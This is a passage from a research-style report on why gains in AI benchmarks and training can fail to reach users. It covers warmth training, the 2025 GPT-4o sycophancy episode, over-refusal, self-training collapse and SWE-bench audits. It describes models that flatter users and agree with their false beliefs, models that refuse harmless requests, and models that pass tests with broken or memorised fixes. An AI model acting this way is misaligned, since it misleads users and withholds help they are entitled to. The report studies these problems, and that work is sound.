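| MedQA | Medical exam questions | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, depending on the task. Adjusted for differences between models and tasks, the average rise was 7.43 percentage points. In their abstract, Ibrahim and colleagues report a rise of 10 to 30 points, which can apply only to particular models and conditions. One example of the errors, from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), is that a warm model might call coughing to prevent a heart attack "an interesting response", while most models will confirm that it is a hoax.

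The researchers also added a sentence about the user's feelings, relationship to the model or stakes to each question. In other versions, the user stated a wrong answer as a belief. The gap between warm and original models then changed:

| Content of the user's message | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Question only | 7.4 |
| Question and any emotion | 8.9 |
| Question and sadness | 11.9 |
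| Question and deference to the model | 5.2 |
| Question and a false belief | 11 |
| Question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These estimates come from several separate regressions, so small differences between rows mean little. Sadness had a large effect, but anger, happiness and closeness made no significant difference. The results for false beliefs show an increase in *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. The original models also made more mistakes when users stated false beliefs, but warmth training made this worse.

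Fine-tuning can damage a model whatever the style of the new data. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points below the original models' to 3 points above. They were consistently lower than the warm models' rates, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of conditions. The 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025), had only two cold models. The published version added GPT-4o, which makes the control more convincing.

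Reply length seems to explain only a little of the rise in errors. Warm replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877 for the original ones, but adjusting for length lowered the estimated rise only from 7.43 to 6.99 points. When the researchers told three of the original models to be warm, without retraining them, accuracy also tended to fall, but the drop was smaller and less consistent.

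Rewriting the training data may have changed some of the facts in it. The researchers compared a random sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals. Even if all 50 were accurate, up to about 6% of the whole set could plausibly have contained changed facts. However, the cold data were rewritten in a similar way without the same effect on accuracy, so rewriting errors alone are an unlikely explanation unless the warm rewrites introduced more of them.

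Standard tests mostly did not show the loss. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. A developer who checked only these two tests would have concluded that four of the five models had become warmer without getting worse in other ways.

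Warmth may still be worth the extra errors to some users. Suppose a warm reply is worth b more to a user than a neutral one, and a right answer is worth c more than a wrong one. On the average figures, the warm model is better for ordinary questions if b is more than about 7% of c, and for questions from sad users if b is more than about 12% of c. Someone who mainly wants company may well value warmth that highly, but someone asking about a drug dose probably would not. Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure b or c.

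The extra errors are a side effect of warmth training. To show overshoot, a study would have to find that making replies even warmer leaves users worse off even when accuracy stays the same. The main comparison has only two levels of warmth and doesn't measure users' welfare, so it cannot show what level of warmth is best.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and unintentionally made it more sycophantic. OpenAI later reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

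OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals to rate the model's responses. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

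A small change in the weights given to different training signals can change which answers training favours. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a frank one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user feedback. If feedback has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, training favours the flattering answer when 2w is greater than 1 − w, or when w is above one-third. Raising the weight of feedback from 30% to 35% would therefore make training favour flattery in such cases, even though feedback would still be informative about most other answers.

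Before the release, the new version generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but its release process had no test for sycophancy. The company decided that the good results outweighed the testers' doubts.

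OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so the company changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The full rollback took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some updates early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

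In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records a user's reaction to one reply, before the user has acted on any advice in it. The ratings may therefore have measured immediate approval accurately but been a poor guide to the value of the conversation. Sycophancy was an unwanted side effect of pursuing approval, and the approval score was inflated if OpenAI read it as a measure of helpfulness.

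The episode shows that a change can test well and satisfy trial users even though its developer soon judges it harmful. OpenAI's account gives no figures for sycophancy before and after the update, so it is unclear how large the harm was. The company also didn't report removing the changes one at a time, so the signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings is a plausible but unproven cause.

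### Long reasoning with a time limit

Many language models work through a problem in text before they answer or act. More of this reasoning can improve a single decision, but it uses time the model could have spent testing its work. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the consequences in 36 engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. In each task, a model starts with something that works but performs poorly, such as a slow program, and tries to improve it. The researchers tested 17 models three times on each task and scored the results from 0 to 1.

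To see why accuracy or quality can peak at a moderate length of reasoning, suppose a model has two hours to improve a program. Each test takes five minutes, and thinking for t minutes before a test improves the program by √t points.

| Minutes of thinking before each test | Tests completed | Total improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.0 |
| 5 | 12 | 26.8 |
| 15 | 6 | 23.2 |
| 55 | 2 | 14.8 |
| 115 | 1 | 10.7 |

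Longer thinking makes every single step better, but beyond five minutes the loss of further attempts outweighs the gain.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro seems to have been well past that point on tasks that involved speeding up programs for graphics processors. In 9 of its 12 attempts, it took fewer than ten actions before time ran out, and it scored 0 on average. The smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 0.24 on the same tasks. On another task, Kimi-K2.6 ran out of time after 2 to 11 steps in all three attempts. Xu and colleagues found this pattern only in models whose weights are public.

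GPT-5.4 and Grok-4-20 had the opposite problem and often stopped after little exploration, with much of their time unused. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, kept testing and revising. In its best attempt at one task, it went through 44 rounds in about 40 minutes and cut a program's running time from roughly 750 milliseconds to 18. Across the models, higher scores went with more steps and longer runs, so the problem was long reasoning between actions rather than long runs themselves.

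Xu and colleagues compared different models and did not vary how long one model reasoned while holding everything else fixed, so their results don't establish a best reasoning length for any model. The models date from the first half of 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may manage their time better.

The researchers did change how persistently models worked by running four of them in different *harnesses*, the software that passes a model's commands to a computer and returns the results. One harness included instructions to keep optimising and not to submit the first working solution. On 25 of the tasks, Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.64 with this harness and 0.21 with a simpler one, while the average cost of an attempt rose from $0.40 to $2.05. The extra cost was worthwhile if a full point on the scale is worth more than about $3.80. Two other models scored 0.13 and 0.20 higher than with the standard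 harness, but GPT-5.4 scored 0.03 lower. The harnesses differ in more than their instructions, so persistence may not explain all of these changes.

### Refusals

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for instructions for making a weapon. A model can refuse more of these by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones that only sound dangerous. A test made up only of harmful requests can't detect this *over-refusal*. The warmth study used such a test, AdvBench, on which a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. The warm models refused about as many harmful requests as the originals did, but the test didn't measure how often they refused harmless ones.

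Harmless requests usually far outnumber harmful ones, so the last few gains in safety come with many more refusals of harmless requests. In a hypothetical example, a model receives 20 harmful requests and 980 harmless ones.

| Setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 12 of 20 | 5 of 980 |
| Moderate | 18 of 20 | 20 of 980 |
| Strict | 20 of 20 | 120 of 980 |

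Going from lenient to moderate blocks 6 more harmful answers and 15 more harmless requests. This is worthwhile if a harmful answer does more than 2.5 times as much damage as a needless refusal. Going from moderate to strict blocks 2 more harmful answers and another 100 harmless requests, so a harmful answer would have to be more than 50 times as bad. Help with a biological weapon certainly would be, but a mildly offensive joke probably wouldn't. The same model can therefore be too strict on one subject and too lenient on another.

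The score for refusing harmful requests rises from 60% to 90% to 100% and doesn't reflect any of this. A developer could also train the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more reliably. A new version that refused 19 of the harmful requests and only 10 of the harmless ones would be better than the moderate setting on both measures.

### Self-training that rises and then collapses

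A model can also lose the ability that its developers are training. Lin, at Meta, studied this in models that learn from their own attempts at programming problems (*Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, 2026). The model writes 16 solutions to each problem, a program checks which work, and training makes successful solutions more likely. Lin mainly used the REINFORCE algorithm and two Qwen-2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters.

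In one long run, the larger model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps. By step 200 it had fallen almost to zero, although the problems and the goal had stayed the same. According to Lin, the model first strengthens useful habits it already has, then narrows to a few brittle patterns that happened to earn rewards.

That curve comes from a single run, but shorter runs showed milder versions of the same pattern. In 47 rounds of 20 steps each, the success rate averaged 34% at its peak and 17% at the end. On average, 78% of the fall happened in a single step, so a developer gets little warning.

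A common precaution is to penalise the model for moving too far from an earlier version of itself. It didn't prevent the collapse in a test with three rounds of 50 steps. The success rate reached at least 94% at some point in every round, but usually ended far lower:

| Penalty | End of round 1 | End of round 2 | End of round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 75% | 22% |
| Constant | 7% | 10% | 8% |
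| Increasing | 0% | 6% | 0% |

Other changes worked better. Lin tried an early-stopping rule that carries the best version of the model forward and ends the next round about three steps after the point where the previous one peaked. He also tried GRPO, an algorithm that judges each solution relative to the others the model wrote for the same problem. These are the larger model's success rates after ten rounds:

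| Method | Final success rate | 95% interval | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 11.8% | 5.2–18.3% | 5 |
| REINFORCE with early stopping | 22.2% | 14.1–28.0% | 3 |
| GRPO | 20.7% | 15.7–25.1% | 5 |
| GRPO with early stopping | 17.0% | 0.0–28.1% | 3 |

Early stopping and GRPO both seem to help, but neither fully solves the problem. With GRPO, the success rate still fell by an average of about 17 points from its peak in a round to the end of that round. One of the three runs that combined the methods did well for nine rounds, then dropped to zero in the tenth. On the smaller model, GRPO reached only 6.8%, compared with 4.9% for REINFORCE.

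The sizes of these effects are also uncertain because success rates differed between sets of problems. On one set of new problems, the larger model scored 25.0% before training and averaged 12.3% after five rounds of REINFORCE. On another set, models trained for five rounds averaged 41.5%. The pattern of rise and collapse is better supported than any particular success rate.

The collapse in Lin's runs differs from overshoot because the function itself got worse, and it was the amount of training that went past its best level. In the reward-model experiments by Gao and colleagues, the score that guided training could keep rising as quality fell. In Lin's runs, the score that guided training fell too, so a developer who watched it could at least see the damage.

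### A formal definition of hidden regression

The harder case is a loss on a function that nobody is watching. Lin describes a model's capabilities by K scores between 0 and 1, c = (c₁, ..., c_K). Applying a training strategy changes these scores by δ = (δ₁, ..., δ_K), and the size of each change depends on the context. The developer chooses one capability, k*, as the target and names a set of protected capabilities that should not get worse. The strategy causes a *hidden regression* on a protected capability j if

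δ_k* > 0 and δ_j < −ε,

where ε is the largest loss the developer will accept.

In Lin's illustration, a change in training raises a model's success rate by 6 points but reduces the variety of its solutions by 4 points and its accuracy on hard problems by 1 point. If variety and accuracy on hard problems are both protected, only the loss of variety counts as a hidden regression when ε is 2 points, but both losses count when ε is half a point.

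Small losses can accumulate over successive updates. If a test allows each update to lower a protected capability by up to 2 points, ten updates that each lower it by 1 point will all pass, even though the total loss is 10 points. A developer can catch this by comparing each new version with the original model as well as with its immediate predecessor.

A regression satisfies the formula even if the developer measured and announced it. Developers miss the loss when they accept every update with δ_k* > 0 and ignore the other scores. The definition also doesn't cover a capability that the developer forgot to list, as Lin acknowledges.

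Lin's experiments are weak evidence for the hidden regressions he claims. In his tests of trained models, gains in Python did not reliably carry over to C++, and success on problems written in languages other than English was about zero under every method. Without C++ scores from before training, these results show a lack of transfer rather than a loss. The warmth study is a better example of a hidden regression. Warmth rose and the average error rate went up by 7.43 points, but MMLU and GSM8K scores showed almost no sign of the increase in errors.

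### Losses that appear after the next update

When a model trains on its own solutions, each version produces the training data for the next, so an update that looks harmless at first may do damage later. *Third Eye* (Dutta, Sneha and colleagues, 2026) tested this by updating five small models twice and comparing each model after each update with its original version.

Each model attempted mathematics or programming problems, retried those it got wrong, and trained on corrections that passed an automatic check. In every run, the researchers made three alternative first updates and chose the one that did best on one set of questions. They scored that update on different questions so that a lucky result on the first set would not count as improvement. The score is the average change in accuracy on three kinds of questions: the kind the model had trained on, harder or different problems in the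 same field, and general knowledge.

| Model | Change after one update (percentage points) | Change after two updates (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 |

Llama-3.2-3B is the clearest case of a delayed loss. After one update it looked about as good as the original, but the second update lowered its accuracy by 6.5 points on the kind of problem it was being trained on and by 3.9 points on related problems. Its general knowledge hardly changed, so testing whether it had forgotten unrelated facts would not have revealed the loss.

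The two Qwen models changed much less, and the result for Qwen3-8B is compatible with either a decline or a small improvement from the second update. Part of the loss in other models may come from how they presented their answers. The scoring program could not extract a number from 10.2% of Llama-3.2-3B's mathematics answers, up from 4.5%, or from 15.1% of SmolLM3-3B's, up from 4.7%. Some of those answers may have contained sound reasoning.

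Each update repeated only two corrected solutions hundreds of times. This narrow training may have caused the damage, but Dutta and colleagues found no clear improvement when they used fewer training steps or more corrections, though their intervals were too wide to rule out a useful gain. With this kind of training, leaving the model unchanged was, on average, at least as good as making two updates for every model they tested.

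### What newer versions get wrong

When developers release a new version of a model, they usually change many things at once. The new version's average score can rise even though it fails on questions that the old one got right. Suppose the old version answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly and the new one answers 550. The new version may have kept all 500 and added 50, or it may have added 150 and lost 100, which a company that relies on those 100 answers will notice.

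Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, counted such losses in models that grade a passage's relevance to a search query from 0 to 3. The researchers kept the instructions the same, changed only the model version and compared the grades with human ones. They counted an item-level regression whenever the older version matched the human grade and the newer one did not.

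Agreement with human grades rose from 46.8% with Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 54.1% with version 3.5 on one set of searches, and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another. But the new version misgraded 5.7% of the items that the old one had graded correctly. Llama 3.1 agreed with people far more often than Llama 3 but had a regression rate of 6.7%.

Some of these items may be borderline cases where either grade is defensible. Random variation could also contribute. Yu and colleagues ran the Gemini Flash models three times and found that overall agreement was very stable, but individual grades could still have changed in ways that cancelled out. Regression rates of a few percent are therefore weak evidence that a model has lost a skill.

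Some drops were much too large for that explanation. When the model graded each passage directly, agreement on the first set of searches fell from 55.8% with GPT-4o mini to 35.6% with GPT-5 mini. But agreement rose from 39.0% to 45.1% when the model first rated how well the passage answered a list of questions. The new model responded differently to instructions written for earlier models, rather than simply being a worse judge, and a user might recover some of the loss by rewriting those instructions.

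### Improvements without a measured loss

Some improvements came without a decline elsewhere. Gemini Flash Lite agreed with human graders more often in each new version, with both grading methods and on both sets of searches. The Llama models improved just as steadily. Both families still got individual items wrong, but neither showed a drop in average agreement that would offset the gains.

Later versions can also reverse a loss. With the question-based grading method, agreement on the first set of searches fell from 47.9% for Qwen2.5-7B to 15.2% for Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56.4% for Qwen3.5-9B. Progress in that model family therefore did not require the loss. Xu and colleagues also found both gains and losses between versions on their engineering tasks. Kimi-K2.6 scored 0.46, up from its predecessor's 0.40, while Qwen-3.6-Plus scored 0.27, down from its predecessor's 0.37.

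Lin tested whether further training could reverse a collapse. He restarted from three points in the long training run and trained for 20 more steps. From the peak, the success rate rose from 63% to 81%. From a later point, when the decline had begun, it recovered from 31% to 77%. From a point after the collapse, it fell from 41% to zero. These results suggest a developer can undo this kind of damage if they catch it early, though each figure comes from one attempt.

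In the warmth study, making a model colder did not always make it more accurate, which is also evidence against treating warmth and accuracy as opposite ends of a single scale. Llama-70B did improve, but Qwen-32B and GPT-4o stayed close to their original accuracy when made colder, even though making them warmer lowered it.

### Inherent trade-offs and faults of method

A trade-off is inherent if no training method could improve one function without worsening the other. By this standard, most of the accuracy loss in the warmth study looks like a flaw in the training method. The training data consisted of warm replies meant to keep the original facts, and a friendly answer to a medical question can be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, or rewarding warmth and accuracy together, though they leave open whether either would work.

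Warmth and accuracy may still conflict when a user is wrong and wants agreement, because even the most tactful correction may feel less warm than agreement. The larger error gaps for sad users and for users with false beliefs fit this explanation, but they don't show how much of the gap careful training could remove.

The GPT-4o episode and the self-training collapse look more clearly like faults in the training method. OpenAI could restore a less sycophantic version within days, and in Lin's runs a better version of the model existed before each collapse. Stopping in time is not easy when most of the decline happens in one step, but the loss of programming ability is not inevitable.

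Better training can ease the trade-offs in reasoning time and refusals, but it can't remove them. When a task has a deadline, a model that spends longer thinking has less time for testing, although a faster model can do more of both. A model that recognises harmful requests more accurately will make fewer wrong refusals and give harmful help less often, but two people can send the same words with different intentions. If the model can't tell them apart, it must either help both or refuse both.

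## How much of a benchmark gain survives until someone benefits from it?

Software is a good field for tracing a gain from test score to use, because much of the work happens in public. Programmers propose a change to a shared project as a *pull request*, and the project's *maintainers*, who look after its code, decide whether to merge it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of AI programming, has 500 problems that programmers have already solved in 12 open-source projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code. It passes if the tests that failed before now pass and the tests that already passed still do. These tests are a proxy for the maintainer's judgement, but a maintainer may reject a change that passes them all.

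### What maintainers accept

In March 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the two judgements. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, 265 that had passed the tests and 31 that had failed, and said whether they would merge each one. The pull requests came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 from autumn 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. They did not know who or what had written each change.

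The reviewers accepted only 68% of the human changes, although all of them had previously been merged. On average they rated these changes about 90% of the way to acceptable, so many of the rejections were probably over small points of taste. METR treats 68% as the best result anyone could expect from these reviewers and divides the models' acceptance rates by it. For example, a model that passes the tests on 58% of problems and has its solutions accepted on 23%, which is close to the study's average, has a raw gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 23% by 0.68 gives 34%, so the adjusted gap is 24 points. METR's actual averages are 34.9 points before the adjustment and 24.2 after.

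The adjustment assumes that reviewers wrongly reject good AI code as often as good human code. It is also based on only 47 changes. With a sample that small, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. In the example, the gap would be 16 points at the lower rate and 30 at the higher one. The gap is therefore well established, but its size is less certain than a figure given to a decimal place implies.

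The maintainers rejected code that had passed for different reasons. Some of it didn't fix the problem or broke something else in the project. In those cases the score was inflated, because the model got credit for work it hadn't done. Other code worked but was wordy or ignored the project's conventions, so the improvement was real but the project couldn't use the code as written. The mix of reasons changed between models. Maintainers accepted code from Claude 4 Opus hardly more often than code from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many of the failures were now badly written code instead of broken code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then mainly improved how well the code was written.

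It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The automated score rose 9.6 points a year faster than acceptance, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR counts only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, scikit-learn, the gap seems to have narrowed.

METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, while a human programmer usually revises after a review. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use. On the other hand, METR told them to overlook missing tests, which made the code easier to accept. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and newer models may do better.

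### Errors in the tests

A benchmark score can also rise because a model was trained on the answers. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that every leading model it examined could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the problem description didn't specify. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

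The audit also found errors in the other direction. OpenAI had engineers examine 138 problems that an earlier model, o3, did not solve reliably in 64 attempts. In 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, the tests or the description had serious faults. For example, one test rejected any solution that didn't contain a function with a particular name, which the description never mentioned. The faulty problems made up about 16% of the benchmark. If a model could solve them only by having seen the answers, a model that hadn't seen them could score at most about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so there was little room left to measure progress.

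OpenAI advised developers to switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If every broken task rejected correct work, no model could have scored above 70%, so the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 10% of the total. Some broken tasks have tests that let incomplete fixes through, which human reviewers picked as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks. In others, a model may have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

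Neither audit measures how much of the rise in scores was inflation. A 57-point jump in eight months is too large for the known faults to explain easily, and OpenAI found memorised answers much less often in the second benchmark. Programming ability has surely improved, but these scores are a poor measure of how much.

### The cost of relying on an assistant

A working solution can still save its user very little time. A programmer with an AI assistant has to decide whether to rely on each suggestion or do the work herself. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, model this choice. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one loses β, as in the rule for when an assistant should answer or decline. Here the alternative is that the user does the task herself, which costs her λ in time and effort. She then gets it right with probability *a*, so this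 is worth a − β(1 − a) − λ on average. Accepting a suggestion that is right with probability p is at least as good when

p ≥ a − λ/(1 + β).

With a = 1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5, she accepts when the assistant is at least 75% likely to be right, and doing the task herself is worth 0.5. Here are two invented assistants, each of which reports its chance of being right accurately:

| Per 100 tasks | Assistant A | Assistant B |
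|---|---|---|
| Tasks where it is 95% sure | 40 | 60 |
| Remaining tasks | 60, at 70% | 40, at 50% |
| Right answers on its own | 80 | 77 |
| Value with the user's help | 66 | 74 |

Assistant A is more accurate, but its extra correct answers are on tasks the user redoes anyway. Assistant B gives her 20 more answers she can rely on.

The formula assumes that accepting a suggestion takes no effort. Users usually need to read code before accepting it, and if the effort of reading is set at 0.3, they should accept only when the assistant is at least 90% likely to be right. Assistants that produce more code than anyone can comfortably read may therefore save less effort than one would expect from their accuracy.

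Bansal and colleagues trained models to maximise the team's expected value instead of accuracy. On data about deaths in hospital, a simple model's accuracy fell by 0.4 points from 88.1%, and the team's expected value rose from 0.694 to 0.760. But the value calculated from whether each decision was right fell from 0.800 to 0.765. This second value fell on all four real datasets, with both kinds of model. Expected value can rise when a model becomes more confident in its right answers, even if decisions don't improve. The paper makes a good case that the most accurate model need not be the best partner, but a weak case that this training method produces a better one. Bansal and colleagues also simulated the user, assuming that she chooses rationally and trusts the model's stated confidence.

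Newer evidence comes from a randomised trial METR ran in 2025, in which experienced open-source developers got less done at work when they used AI tools. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) puts the productivity loss at 19%. The result surprised METR, partly because the best models of the time could already solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified.

METR's *Research Update*, published that August, looked for an explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet worked alone on 18 tasks from two projects in the trial, and its solutions passed the human-written tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers examined 15 solutions, including four that had passed, and found none ready to merge. All four passing solutions lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The researchers estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix a passing solution,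 and an average of 42 minutes across all 15. The original programmers had spent about 78 minutes on each task.

Repair time alone doesn't account for the slowdown. On these estimates, a programmer who started from the model's attempt would finish about 36 minutes sooner, before counting the time to instruct the model, wait for it and read its output. To explain the slowdown, those steps would have to take more than 36 minutes, or the repair estimates would have to be too low. METR calls the estimates very rough. The trial tested tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence of how late-2026 tools affect the same developers.

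### From code to released software

Demirer and colleagues measured what developers produced over several months. They combined public records from GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with Microsoft's data on the use of AI tools by more than 100,000 developers. They used a *matched event study*, comparing each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because many people who appeared not to use AI in the same year might have been using it privately. If an adopter's output rises 150% and the matched developer's rises 40%, the estimated effect is 110 percentage points.

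They studied three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the programmer types, interactive agents edit code under supervision, and autonomous agents carry out a whole task alone. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes, and a *release* is a numbered version that people can install. The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were:

| Outcome | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Sum, rounded |
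|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | not measured | +30% |

The decline from top to bottom is steep and appears for both autocomplete and interactive agents. A large increase in lines of code may partly reflect wordier code, but that is a less plausible explanation for an increase in commits, especially since the average commit didn't get smaller.

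Comparing the 180% increase in commits with the 30% increase in releases is slightly unfair, however. The figure for releases excludes autonomous agents because they can't publish a release themselves. Without them, the increase in commits is 145%. The totals also add effects from different people, since the autocomplete users adopted their tool in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The estimates for releases cover only the minority of developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption.

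People may also adopt a tool because they are about to start a busy period, which would inflate its measured effect. To check, Demirer and colleagues applied the same method to two products without AI. Subscribers to GitHub Pro showed no lasting rise in commits, while new users of Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different computers, showed a lasting rise of about 23%. Interactive agents have a far larger effect on commits than either product. Their effect on releases is small enough for this bias to matter more, although both products had smaller effects than AI tools at every stage.

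### Why faster coding has a ceiling

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to the human work that remains at each stage. Someone has to review the additional code, combine it with the rest of the project and decide when to publish. How much this limits output depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, which measures how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of another. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. The higher it is, the more easily extra code can make up for scarce reviewing time.

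They use a standard formula from economics, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. If the AI-assisted input to a stage grows by a factor of A and human effort stays the same, output grows by a factor of

G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity, and θ is the weight of the AI-assisted input. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3. With equal weights, which keep the example simple, G = (0.5/A³ + 0.5)^(−1/3):

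| AI-assisted input | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 21% |
| 10 times as much | 26% |
| Unlimited | 26% |

Doubling the input of code brings most of the possible gain. After that, the programmers who review it are fully occupied, and more code only lengthens the queue.

The weight that best fits the autocomplete data is about 0.75, which puts the ceiling for a single stage at 59%. But code passes through five further stages before release. Starting from the measured 228% increase in lines of code, the formula gives:

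| Stage | Measured increase | Increase from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Files changed | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only a little over 9%, almost the same as with the amount of code that autocomplete provided. Interactive agents exceeded that limit and raised releases by 20%, probably because they also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer.

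The fit is good, but it uses two adjustable numbers to match five results, and Demirer and colleagues call the exercise suggestive. The ceiling is sensitive to the elasticity. With equal weights, it is 26% at an elasticity of 0.25, 100% at 0.5 and 700% at 0.75, and there is no ceiling at 1. The formula also keeps human effort at each stage fixed. In practice, a programmer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it, which would raise the ceiling.

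### More apps, but not more use

A release helps people only if someone uses it, so Demirer and colleagues counted new programs in four online stores. Apple's App Store received 30,000 to 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025 and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser also increased, and a long decline on Google Play ended. New releases did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

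Total use did not rise with the number of apps. For the three stores with usage data, the researchers added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months. The totals were flat on Apple's and Google's stores and kept falling on Chrome's. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months grew from about 79% to 86%.

Demirer and colleagues go too far when they take this to rule out the main ways the extra apps could have benefited consumers, including better matches between apps and people with unusual needs. The share of Apple apps that reached ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but if the number of new apps doubled over the same period, the number that reached ten ratings rose by a third. Many satisfied users also never leave a rating. A program that one shopkeeper wrote to track her own stock might be very useful to her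 and still look like a failure in these data.

The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether the new apps are worse or people have no more attention to give. The flat totals are good evidence that use of new apps hasn't increased much so far, but weaker evidence about how much the apps benefit the people who use them.

### Two good studies may not make a chain

Even if both studies are right, multiplying their results doesn't show how much of a gain in coding ability reaches a release. After METR's adjustment, maintainers would merge about half of the AI code that passes the tests, and the 30% increase in releases is a sixth of the 180% increase in commits. Multiplying the two fractions gives about one-twelfth, but it is wrong to read that as the share of the gain that reaches a release.

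Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives the general reason as a *non-composition principle*:

Warr(C₁) ∧ Warr(C₂) ⇏ Warr(C₂ ∘ C₁).

When one inference builds on another, good evidence for each supports the final conclusion only if the second starts from the result of the first. Reynolds lists five things that must match between them, or that need a separate argument where they don't: the system, the kinds of cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period.

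METR's study and the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues differ in all five respects. METR tested models working alone on old problems from three projects, with one attempt each, and recorded whether a maintainer would accept the result. Demirer and colleagues studied people using tools in their own public projects, over different years, and counted what those people produced. Their count of releases already reflects any code that reviewers rejected, so multiplying it by METR's acceptance rate counts the same loss twice.

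A chain can fail even when all five things match. Reynolds describes legal research systems whose high scorers mostly omit important cases, while the low scorers mostly invent citations. To put numbers on this, suppose that lawyers catch every invented citation and no omissions:

| Per 100 drafts | Low-scoring system | High-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts before review | 45, all with invented citations | 5, all with omissions |
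| Faulty drafts after review | 0 | 5 |

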